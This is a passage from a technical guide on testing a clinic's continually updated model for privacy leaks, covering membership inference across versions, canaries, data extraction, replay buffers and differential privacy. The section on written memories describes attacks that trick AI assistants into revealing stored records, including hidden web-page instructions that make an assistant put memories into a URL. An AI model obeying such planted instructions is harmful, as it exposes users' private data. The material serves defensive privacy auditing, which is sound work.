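| Dataset | Update on new data only | Update on all data |
|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 53% → 72% | 52% → 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% → 68% | 59% → 63% |
| Purchase100 | 51% → 58% | 51% → 55% |
| IMDb | 50% → 63% | 50% → 58% |

When the attack could also use LiRA scores, its accuracy on FMNIST was 52% without the earlier version of the model and 79% with it. The attack was less accurate on larger updates, falling to 70% when the update contained 320 new examples instead of 10.

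These are mostly average accuracies, which don't measure how confident an attacker could be about any one person. The study also reports some precision figures, which give the share of accusations that are right. On FMNIST, after an update on all the data, one attack that used both versions had a precision of 86% and found 24% of the update's members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, that implies a false positive rate of about 4%, far above 0.1%. If only 1% of the candidates were members, the same attack's accusations would be right only about 6% of the time.

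**New data or all data.** For small updates, training on only the new examples usually exposed them more than training on all the data, as the table shows. For larger updates, training on all the data could expose them more. On CIFAR-10, going from 250 to 8,000 new examples reduced the attack's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the model trained on new data only, but by 2 points when it trained on everything. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the higher learning rate they used when training on all the data. The clinic mixes 2,000 new messages with 500 old ones, which falls between the two methods, so it can't infer its risk from these results and has to run the attack itself.

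**Distribution shift.** New data often differ from old data, and a model may have to change a lot to fit them. In an experiment to measure the effect, models learned to tell animals from vehicles, and then the kinds of animals and vehicles changed. In a hard shift, birds replaced cats and cars replaced aeroplanes. In an easy one, dogs replaced cats and trucks replaced cars. When the models were updated on new data only, the ratio attack's accuracy rose from 56% for a slight hard shift to 69% for a complete one. For the easy shift, it fell from 69% to 56%. Precision reached 98% in one of the hard cases. The clinic should therefore separately test any update that introduces unfamiliar data, such as the first month of messages from the new patient app, because a yearly average could hide a month in which the attack was more accurate.

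### Working out when a record arrived

A partner who can tell which update contained a patient's message may learn roughly when the patient fell ill. Jagielski and colleagues tested an attack that compares a record's score between each pair of consecutive versions and looks for the largest change. After two updates on CIFAR-10, the attack correctly identified both whether a record was used in training and which update contained it 50.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After eight updates, it succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing, so its advantage over guessing grew even though its success rate fell.

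These attacks assume that developers add data to the training set but never remove it. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose developers also remove records and sometimes put them back. Comparing one pair of versions at a time can then give the impossible result that a record was removed before it was added. The paper's attack instead passes the outputs from all the versions through a neural network that processes the sequence in both directions to detect when a record was added or removed. In tests on three language models and three image classifiers, it outperformed earlier attacks.

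Fu and colleagues measure an attack's precision and recall over versions. Suppose a patient's message was in the training set for versions 3 to 6, and an attack predicts versions 4 to 8. Three of the five predicted versions are correct, so precision is 60%. The prediction included three of the four versions whose training set contained the message, so recall is 75%.

An attacker can sometimes get old versions of a model without having saved them. Fu and colleagues point out that DataRobot and H2O, which sell machine-learning platforms, support keeping several versions of a model, and that OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots.

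In the clinic's case, a message that stays in the replay buffer is used in several updates, so its trace may be spread over many pairs of versions. A test that covers only the month in which the message arrived could miss some of the evidence.

### Several models trained on the same data

The clinic might also train a second model on its messages, for example to predict which patients will miss appointments. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what an attacker gains from having several models trained on the same dataset for different tasks.

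They define an attacker's advantage as the gap between the true and false positive rates. Their first theorem is that the best possible attacker never loses advantage from seeing another model:

$$\text{Adv}(\mathcal{A}^*_{k+1}) \ge \text{Adv}(\mathcal{A}^*_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}^*_k$ is the best attacker with access to $k$ models. The result holds for any models, because an attacker can always ignore the extra one. It doesn't guarantee that any particular attack will improve.

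How much the attacker gains depends on whether the models leak different things. Huang and colleagues give a formula for this amplification. If all $k$ models leak equally and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$ between its signals, the formula simplifies to

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Six models with unrelated signals have an amplification of 6. With a correlation of 0.9, it is only about 1.1.

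To measure the effect, the researchers trained classifiers for different features of celebrities' faces. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC rose from 0.656 with three models to 0.706 with four, 0.743 with five and 0.782 with six. However, the paper's main results give 0.732 for the same three tasks, almost as high as the figure for five models here, so the size of the increase is less reliable than its direction.

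Combining models also helped the attacker in a test on medical images. Three models used the same pictures of skin lesions, one to predict the diagnosis, one the patient's age and one the lesion's location. The attack had an AUC of 0.829 with the best single model and 0.886 with all three. The age model contributed even though it was almost useless to an attacker on its own, with an AUC of 0.521. Testing each model separately could therefore miss the risk of releasing them together. On a set of face images, combining three models raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 5.1% to 10.5%.

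The theorem still applies to successive versions, since an attacker can ignore an extra version just as easily as an extra model. But the measured increase from three to six models cannot be used to predict what a partner gains from six versions, because those models had different tasks and had all trained on the record. The clinic's versions do the same task and each starts from the previous one, so the April and May versions probably leak much the same information about a message from March. By the formula, the second of them would add little. The February version had not trained on the message, so it helps by giving the attacker a baseline.

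### How far the attacks work outside the laboratory

Membership inference on large language models has often done little better than guessing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training on huge datasets for only a few passes. Dodd and colleagues add that large text collections contain many near-duplicates, so leaving out one passage barely changes the model. The loss also averages over many tokens, most of which carry no information about membership.

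Some of the weak results may also be due to weak attacks. Dodd and colleagues cite work by Jamie Hayes and colleagues in which LiRA kept improving against GPT-2 models as the number of reference models rose to 256. A model that resists attacks on its original training data may also still leak data from a small update. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for ten passes over a few thousand blog posts, and an attack on one of the resulting models had an AUC of 0.832. The clinic's monthly updates resemble this fine-tuning more than training on the whole web.

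*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) makes the broader objection that, unless the training data cover a whole population, a person can plausibly deny having been included, because the attack may have found somebody else with similar details. If the data do cover everyone, learning that a person was included reveals nothing new. The paper also cites a review in which no attack met four conditions at once: the target model was not overfitted, it was accurate, the inferences were reliable, and the attack required reasonable resources.

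The deniability argument is strongest for tables of common details such as age and postcode. It is weaker for a message in the patient's own words, which is much harder to attribute to somebody else. Revealing membership can do harm even if the clinic trained on every patient's messages, because an outsider might not know who its patients were. The test is limited, however, because the attacker must already have the text of the message, or something close to it. A partner might have it from a referral, but most strangers would not.

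### Choosing the test records

A badly chosen sample can make an attack look better than it is. Suppose the clinic used messages from March as members and messages from April as non-members. If a flu outbreak ended in March, the attack could separate the groups by looking for mentions of fever, without detecting any trace of training. Jagielski and colleagues avoided this mistake when they studied distribution shift by drawing members and non-members from the same shifted distribution.

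The clinic can do the same by randomly setting aside some of each month's messages before training. It should assign all of a patient's messages to the same group, since a follow-up message may repeat an earlier one. Huang and colleagues similarly kept all images of one skin lesion in the same group. The clinic can also train a classifier to separate the two groups without using the model. If the classifier does better than chance, the samples differ in some way unrelated to membership.

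The choice of attack also matters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, found that attacks with the same false positive rate can flag very different records. Even runs of the same attack disagreed when only the random seed changed. They measured agreement as the number of records flagged by both runs divided by the number flagged by at least one. For attacks that involve randomness, agreement averaged less than 0.4. At 0.4, two runs that each flag 100 training messages would have about 57 flagged messages in common.

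A message that one attack misses may therefore still be at risk. By combining attacks and repeated runs, Wang and colleagues increased the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate fivefold on CIFAR-10. The clinic could also combine them, but it would have to set a new threshold for the combined attack. If it counted every message that any run flagged, false alarms would accumulate too.

Some groups can also be much more exposed than the overall rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues studied datasets in which a model relies on misleading patterns, such as using a watery background to recognise water birds. Minority groups that did not fit the pattern were up to about 10 times more vulnerable to LiRA than other groups in image datasets, and about four times more vulnerable in text datasets. The clinic should calculate separate rates for messages about rare conditions or in less common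 languages, although rates for small groups will be uncertain.

### Reducing the cost

LiRA can require tens to hundreds of reference models, and training each one normally takes as much computation as training the target. If the clinic trained 64 reference models through the original training and 12 updates, it would need 832 rounds of training. To test the March update alone, the clinic can start every reference model from the real February version and rerun only that month's training, leaving out different messages for different models. This takes much less computation, and it is a realistic attack because the partners have the February version. However, this test would not measure leakage of messages from earlier months.

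Newer attacks need fewer reference models. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a small number of models to imitate the target closely, and reports better results than earlier attacks with less than 5% of the computation. The simplest attacks by Jagielski and colleagues need even less computation, because they use the earlier version of the model for comparison and need only one reference model to set the threshold.

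Dodd and colleagues estimate LiRA's success without training any reference models. For image classifiers, they find the loss that only 0.1% of training examples exceed, then measure the share of examples not used in training that exceed it. A large share means that training has removed many high losses, which suggests that the model has memorised difficult examples. Across 10 types of image classifier and four datasets, this share predicted LiRA's true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. For five GPT-2 models, whose losses showed no such pattern, the AUC of a simple loss attack predicted it better, with a typical error of 1.8 points.

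Such estimates could help the clinic compare ways of training its model, or notice a month when leakage rises sharply. They are too imprecise to show that the model meets a 2% threshold, and they don't identify which patients are at risk. The clinic could calculate them for every update and run the full attack before sending a version to its partners.

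## Testing what can be extracted from weights, replay buffers and written memories

Extraction means recovering something the attacker did not already have, such as a phone number or the text of a patient's message. It needs separate tests from membership inference, because a record can leave a detectable trace in a model even if no one can rebuild the record from it.

### Canaries and exposure

When a model outputs a plausible phone number, a tester has to find out whether the model memorised it or produced it by luck. Testers can solve this problem with canaries, which are pieces of text they add to the training data. Because the tester draws a canary's content at random, only training can make the right answer more likely than the alternatives. Carlini (2019), in *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, added the sentence "the random number is 281265017" to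 a standard text collection and trained a small language model on it. When prompted with the first four words, the model did not produce the number, so a tester who read only the output might have concluded that the number was safe. But the model gave that number a higher probability than any other nine-digit number, and it completed the number correctly when the prompt included the first four digits.

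Exposure measures how much easier the model makes it to guess a canary $s$:

$$\text{Exposure}(s)=\log_2|\mathcal{S}|-\log_2\text{Rank}(s)$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible canaries, and the rank is the true canary's position when the tester sorts them by loss, lowest first. Suppose the clinic plants a message containing a code chosen at random from $2^{20}$ (about a million) possibilities. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is 20 bits and an attacker's first guess will be right. If it ranks 1,024th, its exposure is 10 bits, and an attacker needs 1,024 guesses instead of about half a million on average. For a canary that was never in the training data, every rank is equally likely, so half of such canaries have an exposure of 1 bit or less, and only one in 1,024 reaches 10 bits.

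Sorting every candidate is impractical for long secrets, so Carlini et al. estimate a secret's rank by scoring a random sample of candidates and fitting a curve to the scores. Attackers can also avoid trying every candidate by building a secret piece by piece and extending only the most probable beginnings. Carlini et al. recovered 16-digit credit card numbers this way with tens of thousands of queries. Stopping training early is not a reliable defence, because exposure peaked before the model began to overfit.

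Computing exposure requires only a loss, so the clinic can measure it even though its model outputs labels instead of text. The clinic can give each canary an arbitrary label, such as "urgent", and rank the million possible versions of the message by their loss on that label. If the clinic built its model from a language model and also trained it to predict the text of messages, partners could rank possible wordings directly, which would probably reveal more.

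### How quickly a model forgets a record

Exposure can fall as training continues. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines forgetting in terms of an attack $\mathcal{A}$, a success rate $\alpha$ and a number of training steps $k$. A training process has forgotten a record if, $k$ steps after it last used the record, the attack's success rate is no higher than $\alpha$. For example, $\mathcal{A}$ could be a membership attack and $\alpha$ could be 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. A stronger attack might still succeed on a record that counts as forgotten under $\mathcal{A}$.

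The researchers inserted test records in two ways, called Poison and Inject. In Poison, the training data includes the records from the start, and the researchers remove them after a set number of steps. This resembles pretraining on sensitive data and then fine-tuning on something else. In Inject, the model trains on the records at one chosen point in training and then continues without them. This suits very large datasets that a model passes through only once or a few times.

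| Model | Test records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Injected 10 times, halfway through training | Precision of a membership attack fell to about 65% after 10 more passes through the data |
| Speech recogniser | Canaries repeated 20 times, removed after 50,000 steps | Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in 10,000 steps, and to about 2 after another 40,000 |
| Language model | One batch of canaries, with 1 to 100 copies of each | Exposure fell from about 2 to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps |

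The first drop for the speech recogniser made its canaries about 330 times harder to guess. Repeated and unusual records took longer to fade. The attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% when the image classifier had trained on 10 copies of a record, but was already below that level after 200 steps when it had trained on one copy. Records from just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate also faded more slowly, because each later step changed the weights less.

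However, this forgetting depends on the attacker not knowing the exact details of training. Someone who knows the whole training set and the order of the batches can repeat the training with and without a record, then check which result matches the real model. If training is deterministic, the two results never become identical. In a test on pictures of clothing, this attack was still 97% accurate after 95 more passes through the data. By contrast, Jagielski and colleagues proved for a simple averaging model that the remaining evidence shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$ when later data arrive at random and the attacker does not know them.

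The clinic's partners do not know the other patients' messages, so they cannot repeat the training. But the clinic's updates are short. If it processes 50 messages per step and goes through the 2,500 messages three times, an update takes 150 steps and a year of updates takes 1,800. The experiments needed thousands or tens of thousands of steps. A partner that saved the March version can also attack it at any time, so later forgetting protects patients only from people who never had that version.

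More recently, in *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted sensitive text at different phases of training in six larger language models, each with a billion parameters, and also found that models can forget text that does not recur. In a separate comparison, models memorised a password better when it appeared in a smaller body of training text. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend putting sensitive data early in training and diluting them with a lot of other text. The clinic's monthly updates do the opposite, since the newest messages always come last and in a small batch.

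### Why replay restarts the clock

The count $k$ starts from the last time the model trained on a record. If a message from March stays in the replay buffer for a year, every update resets $k$ to zero, and forgetting can begin only once the message leaves the buffer. In Carlini's experiment, exposure jumped each time training reached the canary and fell only slightly before training reached it again.

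Replay also makes the model train on some messages more often. With three passes per monthly update, the model trains three times on an ordinary message and 39 times on one that stays in the buffer for a year. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the danger of models repeating their pretraining data word for word, especially text that occurs fewer than four times. Even if that argument applied to small monthly updates, it would not cover the messages in the buffer.

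Direct evidence on replay is less clear. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares a language model with a successor that continued training on text, a third of which came from the original collection. The share of outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from that collection fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. In *Code Division Modulation Layers Against Forgetting and Inference in Continual Gait Identification*, Milani (2026) trained a model to recognise people by their walk, adding a new group at each of four stages. After the last stage, a membership attack on the first group had an AUC of 57.0% without replay and 54.7% when the model replayed 30% of the old data. For the second group, 10% replay raised the AUC from 57.8% to 60.8%, while 30% replay left it almost unchanged. These figures are for whole groups, so they do not show how well the attack worked on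 the recordings that the model replayed.

In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) followed individual images through ten stages of training. They first gave each image a memorisation score, the average probability of the correct label when the image is in the training data minus the average when it is not. An image with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.40 would score 0.55. They counted images scoring above 0.25 as memorised. Accuracy on these images dropped sharply over the next two stages with a buffer of 500 images, but stayed high with access to all the old data. It also dropped a lot with a distillation method that saved no images, but not immediately to zero, so some trace of the images may have remained in the weights.

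The scores came from networks trained on random halves of the whole dataset at once, and Kozal and colleagues warn that such offline scores may not reflect what a continually trained model memorises. The scores also depend on the rest of the training data. Images from the same ten classes scored lower when a network learned only those ten than when it learned all 100. In another test, the researchers attached a simple classifier to a network's internal features at different stages of training. The classifier correctly labelled many of the supposedly memorised images even when it used features from stages devoted to other classes, so general features were often enough to classify them.

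The clinic therefore should not score its messages once and assume the same patients will be exposed next year. Recalculating the scores for every version would take a lot of computation, because leaving a message out of the March update changes the starting point of all later updates. Canaries avoid this because the tester compares each one with random alternatives instead of retraining the model without it.

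### Records that become extractable later

Testing each message once, just after the model trains on it, isn't enough for the clinic, because later training on new data can make old records more exposed again. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, give some support for testing early. They attacked image classifiers at regular points during training and found that the final risk to the most exposed records was largely set early on, but those classifiers trained on the same data throughout.

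Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, ran their main experiments on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They inserted email addresses from the energy company Enron into encyclopedia articles, each address exactly once, and fine-tuned the model on the articles. After every tenth of the training, they saved a version of the model, gave it 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and searched its answers for the addresses.

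The prompts could not extract some addresses just after the model trained on them, but could do so later. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation. In their experiments, it accounted for up to a third of memorised addresses, and late in training it was about three times as common as immediate memorisation.

To find out whether these addresses would have become extractable anyway, the researchers took four of them and repeated the intervening training seven times with different data. The addresses became extractable in only 36% of the trials on average. The researchers then removed later training text that contained the names in the addresses. Of 177 addresses that had become extractable through assisted memorisation, only 10 remained so. The clinic's test could therefore find nothing extractable about a patient called Maria Keller in March but extract her details in May, because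 the model had since trained on messages from several other Marias.

Borkar and colleagues also fine-tuned ten models from the same starting point, the first on a tenth of the addresses, the second on two tenths, and so on. They extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. Part of the increase came from the first tenth, which every model was trained on. The number of addresses they could extract from that tenth rose more than sevenfold as they added the rest.

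In another experiment, the researchers deleted every address they had managed to extract and fine-tuned the model again without them. Other addresses then became extractable. Only after four rounds did the same prompts extract nothing, and different prompts might still have extracted more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining on unchanged data exposed fewer, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the whole effect. If the clinic honours one patient's deletion request, it should also retest for other patients' data.

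Email addresses follow patterns, so a model might sometimes produce a real one by combining a common name with a familiar domain. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Sleeping Secrets*. They trained models on pairs of names and email addresses, then on unrelated text until direct questions recovered fewer of the addresses. Their attack generates guesses from the model, keeps those to which the model assigns the highest probability, and trains a small LoRA module on them. It uses no real private data, yet it raised recovery of 100 target addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. Attaching the same modules to a model that had once trained on the targets raised recovery from 42% to 63%. Recovery did not improve on a matched model that had never trained on them, so the gain depended on the earlier training. The clinic's partners could try a similar attack because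 they have the weights.

The attack was much weaker when names and private details were linked at random. This may help explain why Jagielski and colleagues saw steady forgetting in language models, since their canaries were random tokens that no later text resembled. Canaries made only of random codes could therefore underestimate the risk to real patients, so the clinic should also plant some with realistic names.

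### Recovering the text added between two versions

A partner with two versions can look for text that became more probable between them. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, call the total increase a phrase's differential score:

$$\text{DS}(t_1\dots t_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[M'(t_i\mid t_{<i})-M(t_i\mid t_{<i})\bigr]$$

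$M$ and $M'$ are the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to each word, given the words before it. Suppose the old version gives the words "tested for lupus" probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.01, and the new one gives them 0.10, 0.65 and 0.46. The score is the sum of the increases, 0.55. A stock phrase such as "thank you very much" is far more probable in both versions, but it scores close to zero because its probability hardly changes. The attacker builds phrases word by word and keeps the highest-scoring ones, and so does not need to know what the new data contain.

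In one test, the researchers trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 messages added from a newsgroup about Middle Eastern politics. A search that compared the two versions, starting from the word "Turkey", returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase occurred six times in the new messages and never in the comments. An equivalent search using only the new version did not find it among the top 10,000 results. Other results matched no message word for word but still revealed what people had been discussing.

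Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that continuing to train an existing model, as the clinic does, exposed canaries more than retraining from scratch. Mixing in public text did not reliably protect them. But when the researchers continued training on public text after the private data and released only the final version, a five-word canary's score dropped from 3.27 to 0.26 out of a possible 5. The clinic could end each update this way, then check that the extra training had not damaged accuracy or made older records extractable. Showing users only the most probable next words also reduced leakage, but that would not help against partners who have the model files.

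These were small models by current standards. *TRACE* (2026) applies the idea to the weights of large language models before and after a developer removes data. It compares the numbers that represent each token in the two versions, uses the differences to shortlist tokens from the removed text, and assembles them into fluent sequences. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) instead combines the two versions' predictions to steer generated text toward the deleted data.

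Classifiers can also leak information about an update. *Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) sent the same 100 inputs to an image classifier before and after an update and recorded how its answers changed. A second network, trained on 10,000 practice updates to a separate model built for the attack, interpreted these changes. When the update contained a single photograph, the attack identified its label 96% of the time, against 10% for guessing. With 100 photographs, it identified the most common label 29% of the time. The clinic's updates are 25 times larger than that, so this attack would probably reveal less about any one message.

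An attacker who has the weights may learn more. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* reports experiments on chest X-rays in which comparing the weights before and after deletion reduced the error of the reconstructed images from 0.208 to 0.064.

### Replay buffers, generators and stored features

The clinic has to test who can open a raw replay buffer and where copies of it end up. It can put a few made-up messages in the buffer, each with a unique phone number, and search for those numbers in backups, error logs, test datasets and the files it sends to partners. It should also try to open the buffer from every type of staff account.

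How the clinic chooses which messages to keep also affects the risk. Kozal and colleagues found that large buffers worked better when they held examples with high estimated memorisation, while ordinary examples mattered more in small buffers. If the clinic enlarged its buffer and chose messages only to improve the model's accuracy, it might keep those from its most unusual patients.

A generator that produces imitation messages needs its own canaries. The clinic could generate 100,000 messages and search them for canaries and for long passages that match the generator's training messages. It should run the same search against real messages that the generator never trained on, since stock polite phrases will match both sets. It should also avoid sharing successive versions of the generator, since earlier work, which *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* builds on, recovered fine-tuning data from image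 generators by comparing them before and after fine-tuning.

Some systems store features, the lists of numbers a network computes from each record. To test whether text can be recovered from them, the clinic can compute features for messages that contain no patient data, train a decoder to turn those features back into text, and run it on the stored features. The clinic then measures the share of names, numbers and medical terms that the decoder recovers. If a system stores the average features of groups of messages, the clinic should check the smallest group, because the average for a group of one is that message's features.

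In Milani's gait study, one method passed 16,384 bytes of learned parameters to the next stage for each group of people, while another passed only a four-byte random seed. The parameters came from people's data, so they need to be tested for extractable information, but a seed chosen without looking at the data cannot reveal anything about those people.

### Written memories

Suppose the clinic also gives its receptionists an AI assistant that saves past requests and looks up similar ones when a new request arrives. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this kind of memory in two assistants built on GPT-4o. One answered clinicians' questions about health records and the other shopped online. Each assistant's memory held 200 records, and the attacker could only send requests to the assistant.

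The attacker asks the assistant to return the past requests it has just looked up, in a form that suits its normal work. For example, the shopping assistant could type them into a search box. With 30 prompts, the attack extracted 50 past requests from the health assistant and 26 from the shopping assistant. Without the instruction about form, it extracted only six from the shopping assistant.

The health assistant looked up four records for each prompt, so 30 prompts could have reached 120 records. Many lookups overlapped, so the prompts reached only 55 different records, 50 of which leaked. The main limit was therefore the variety of the prompts. A tester who uses 30 similar prompts will underestimate what an attacker with more varied prompts could extract.

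When the health assistant's memory grew from 50 records to 500, the number the attack extracted rose from 31 to 59, but the share fell from 62% to 12%. The clinic should report both figures, since the share alone would make the larger memory look safer even though it exposed more records. The attack also extracted more when the assistant matched requests by spelling (50 of 200 records) than when it used one of the methods that match by meaning (20 of 200).

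Giving each user a separate memory prevents one user from reading another's records in this way. But *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) found that assistants can leak a user's memories to outside tools, such as a booking service, by including them in requests. An attack using these requests extracted 80% of records with unlimited attempts and 47% with 20 attempts. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes another attack, in which hidden instructions on a web page make the assistant put memories into a web address and open it, which sends them to the attacker.

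The clinic can test all three routes by filling a test account's memory with artificial records. It tries to extract them from a second account, connects a dummy tool that logs everything it receives, and has the assistant read pages containing hidden instructions. It should count the distinct records that leak by each route.

### A test schedule for the clinic

The clinic's retention rule calls for 100 canaries. Training the real model on all of them could fill much of a monthly batch with artificial messages, so the clinic can instead add them to the training data of a test copy that it updates in the same way and never releases. The real model then serves as a control because it has never trained on the canaries.

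The clinic divides the canaries into four groups of 25. Two groups contain random codes and two contain invented patient names, each combining one of 1,024 first names with one of 1,024 surnames, which again gives $2^{20}$ possibilities. For each type, one group goes through a single update and the other stays in the replay buffer for a year. A canary counts as recovered if it ranks first. The clinic also records the median exposure of each group, because a rise from 2 to 15 bits is a warning even when no canary ranks first. Even if none of the 25 canaries in a group is recovered, the true recovery rate could be as high as about 11%.

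| When | Test | Result that needs investigation |
|---|---|---|
| After every update | Rank all the canaries, old and new, using the latest version alone and then together with the previous one | Any canary recovered, or a group's exposure rising |
| Every month | Search for the buffer's marked messages in backups, logs and partners' files | Any marked message outside the buffer |
| Every three months | Fine-tune a spare copy of the test model on its own guesses, then rank the old canaries again | Any canary recovered only after fine-tuning |
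| After removing patients' data | Repeat the canary test for everyone who remains | Any newly recovered canary |
| Before using a generator or stored features | Search generated messages for matches, or try to decode the features | More matches than with unused messages, or any personal detail decoded |
| Before launching the assistant, and after changing its model, lookup method or tools | Try to extract artificial records through a second account, a dummy tool and hidden instructions | Any record leaked |

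The clinic should also start a new set of canaries when it changes how it trains the model. *TRAP* (2026), a study of sensitive details in data including clinical case reports, examines how training time, the amount of data, the learning rate and model size affect memorisation. Changing any of these could make the old results a poor guide to the next version.

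## Limiting privacy loss over many updates with differential privacy

Membership attacks and canaries can find leaks, but they cannot rule out a leak that a better attack would find. With differential privacy, the clinic can set a limit on privacy loss before training that holds against every attack, known or unknown. The method adds random noise, which lowers accuracy, and the limit gets weaker each time another update uses the same person's data.

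### The definition

Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains an extra message. Researchers call such datasets neighbours. A training process $A$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

ε limits how much the extra message can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often $10^{-5}$. If ε is 0.5, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65, so the message can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely, plus δ.

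This also limits membership inference. An attack's output depends on the patient's message only through the model, so its true positive rate can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate, plus δ. The clinic's retention rule allows a true positive rate of up to 2% at a false positive rate of 1%. Ignoring δ, any ε up to ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees that the model meets the rule, and ε = 0.5 limits the true positive rate to 1.65% at the same false positive rate.

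### Private gradient descent

In ordinary training, one unusual message can move the weights a long way. The usual remedy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which caps the effect of each message and then adds enough noise to obscure it:

1. Pick a random batch, for example about 50 of the 2,500 messages in a monthly update.
2. Compute each message's gradient, which is the change in the weights that would best reduce the loss on that message. If the gradient is longer than a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
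3. Add up the gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$.
4. Divide by the batch size, change the weights accordingly and add the step's privacy loss to a running account.

If $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is, so no message can move the sum by more than 1.

Step 4 divides the noise by the batch size, so the noise affects large batches less. Random selection also reduces the privacy loss at each step, because each message has only a 2% chance of being in a given batch and the attacker doesn't know which batches contain it. A small monthly update is hard to protect because the clinic can't have both large batches and a low chance of selection. The clinic also has to clip and add noise for replayed messages, not only for new ones.

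### What the guarantee protects

An ε value means little without its unit. The extra item in the definition could be a word, a message, everything a patient ever wrote or a whole month of data. Suppose each of the clinic's updates has an ε of 0.5 for a single message. Adding up the losses gives these limits after 12 updates:

| What the attacker tries to detect | Limit on ε |
|---|---|
| A message used in one update and never replayed | 0.5 |
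| A message used in all 12 updates | 6 |
| A patient who writes once a month, without replay | 6 |
| A patient who writes three times a month, without replay | 18 |
| A patient who writes once a month, with every message replayed until the end of the year | 39 |
| One month's 2,000 new messages as a whole | 1,000 |

The model uses the patient's first message 12 times, the second 11 times and so on, for a total of 78 uses at 0.5 each, which gives the figure of 39. An ε of 6 already allows a result to become about 400 times as likely, so the last three limits are useless in practice. A clinic that announced "ε = 0.5" without naming the unit could be right about each message while giving its most frequent correspondents almost no guarantee.

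The clinic can protect patients directly by sampling patients instead of messages, combining each patient's gradients, and clipping the combined gradient. The limit on privacy loss in a month is then the same for a patient who writes three times as for one who writes once. If the clinic also lets each patient's messages take part in at most four updates, the total privacy loss for any patient is at most 2.

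None of this covers the 100,000 messages in the original training, unless the clinic trained on those with differential privacy too. Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, similarly note that a guarantee for the fine-tuning data may mean little if another organisation pretrained the model on data containing private information.

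### Adding up the loss over many releases

Simple addition always gives a valid limit, but it assumes that every release leaks as much as possible in the same direction. In practice, some releases make a patient's presence look more likely and others less likely, so the evidence partly cancels out. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove a result that researchers call advanced composition. For $k$ releases, each with the same ε and δ, the total is

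$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

with a total allowance of $k\delta+\delta'$. The analyst chooses $\delta'$, and a smaller value gives a larger ε.

Suppose the clinic released a new version every day for a year, at ε = 0.1 each time. Adding the daily values gives a total ε of 36.5. With $\delta'=10^{-5}$, the first term of the formula is 9.2 and the second is 3.8, for a total of about 13.0. This is much lower, but the guarantee is still very weak because $e^{13}$ is over 400,000.

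The formula does not help with the monthly updates, because for 12 releases at ε = 0.5 it gives 12.2, twice the figure from simple addition. Modern software tracks the distribution of the privacy loss for the noise in use. If each monthly update amounted to a single release with Gaussian noise at ε = 0.5 and δ = $10^{-5}$, exact accounting would give a total ε of about 2 for all 12, with the same δ overall. The clinic should therefore keep each update's noise settings, since a later auditor cannot do this calculation from the ε values alone.

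When each person's data appear in only one update, the limit on privacy loss for the whole sequence is the largest ε of any single update, rather than the sum of them all. This rule is called parallel composition. Many papers on private continual learning depend on it, but it doesn't hold when someone's data appear in more than one update, as when a patient writes in two different months.

The guarantee has to cover the whole sequence of versions, as *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) requires in its definition of continual release. It should also cover attackers who choose their inputs after seeing earlier versions. For example, a partner could study the April version and then send the clinic messages designed to make the May version reveal more. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2026) examines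 the difference between protection against such an attacker and protection against one who fixes all the inputs in advance. The clinic should check which kind of attacker a method's proof covers.

### Tree aggregation

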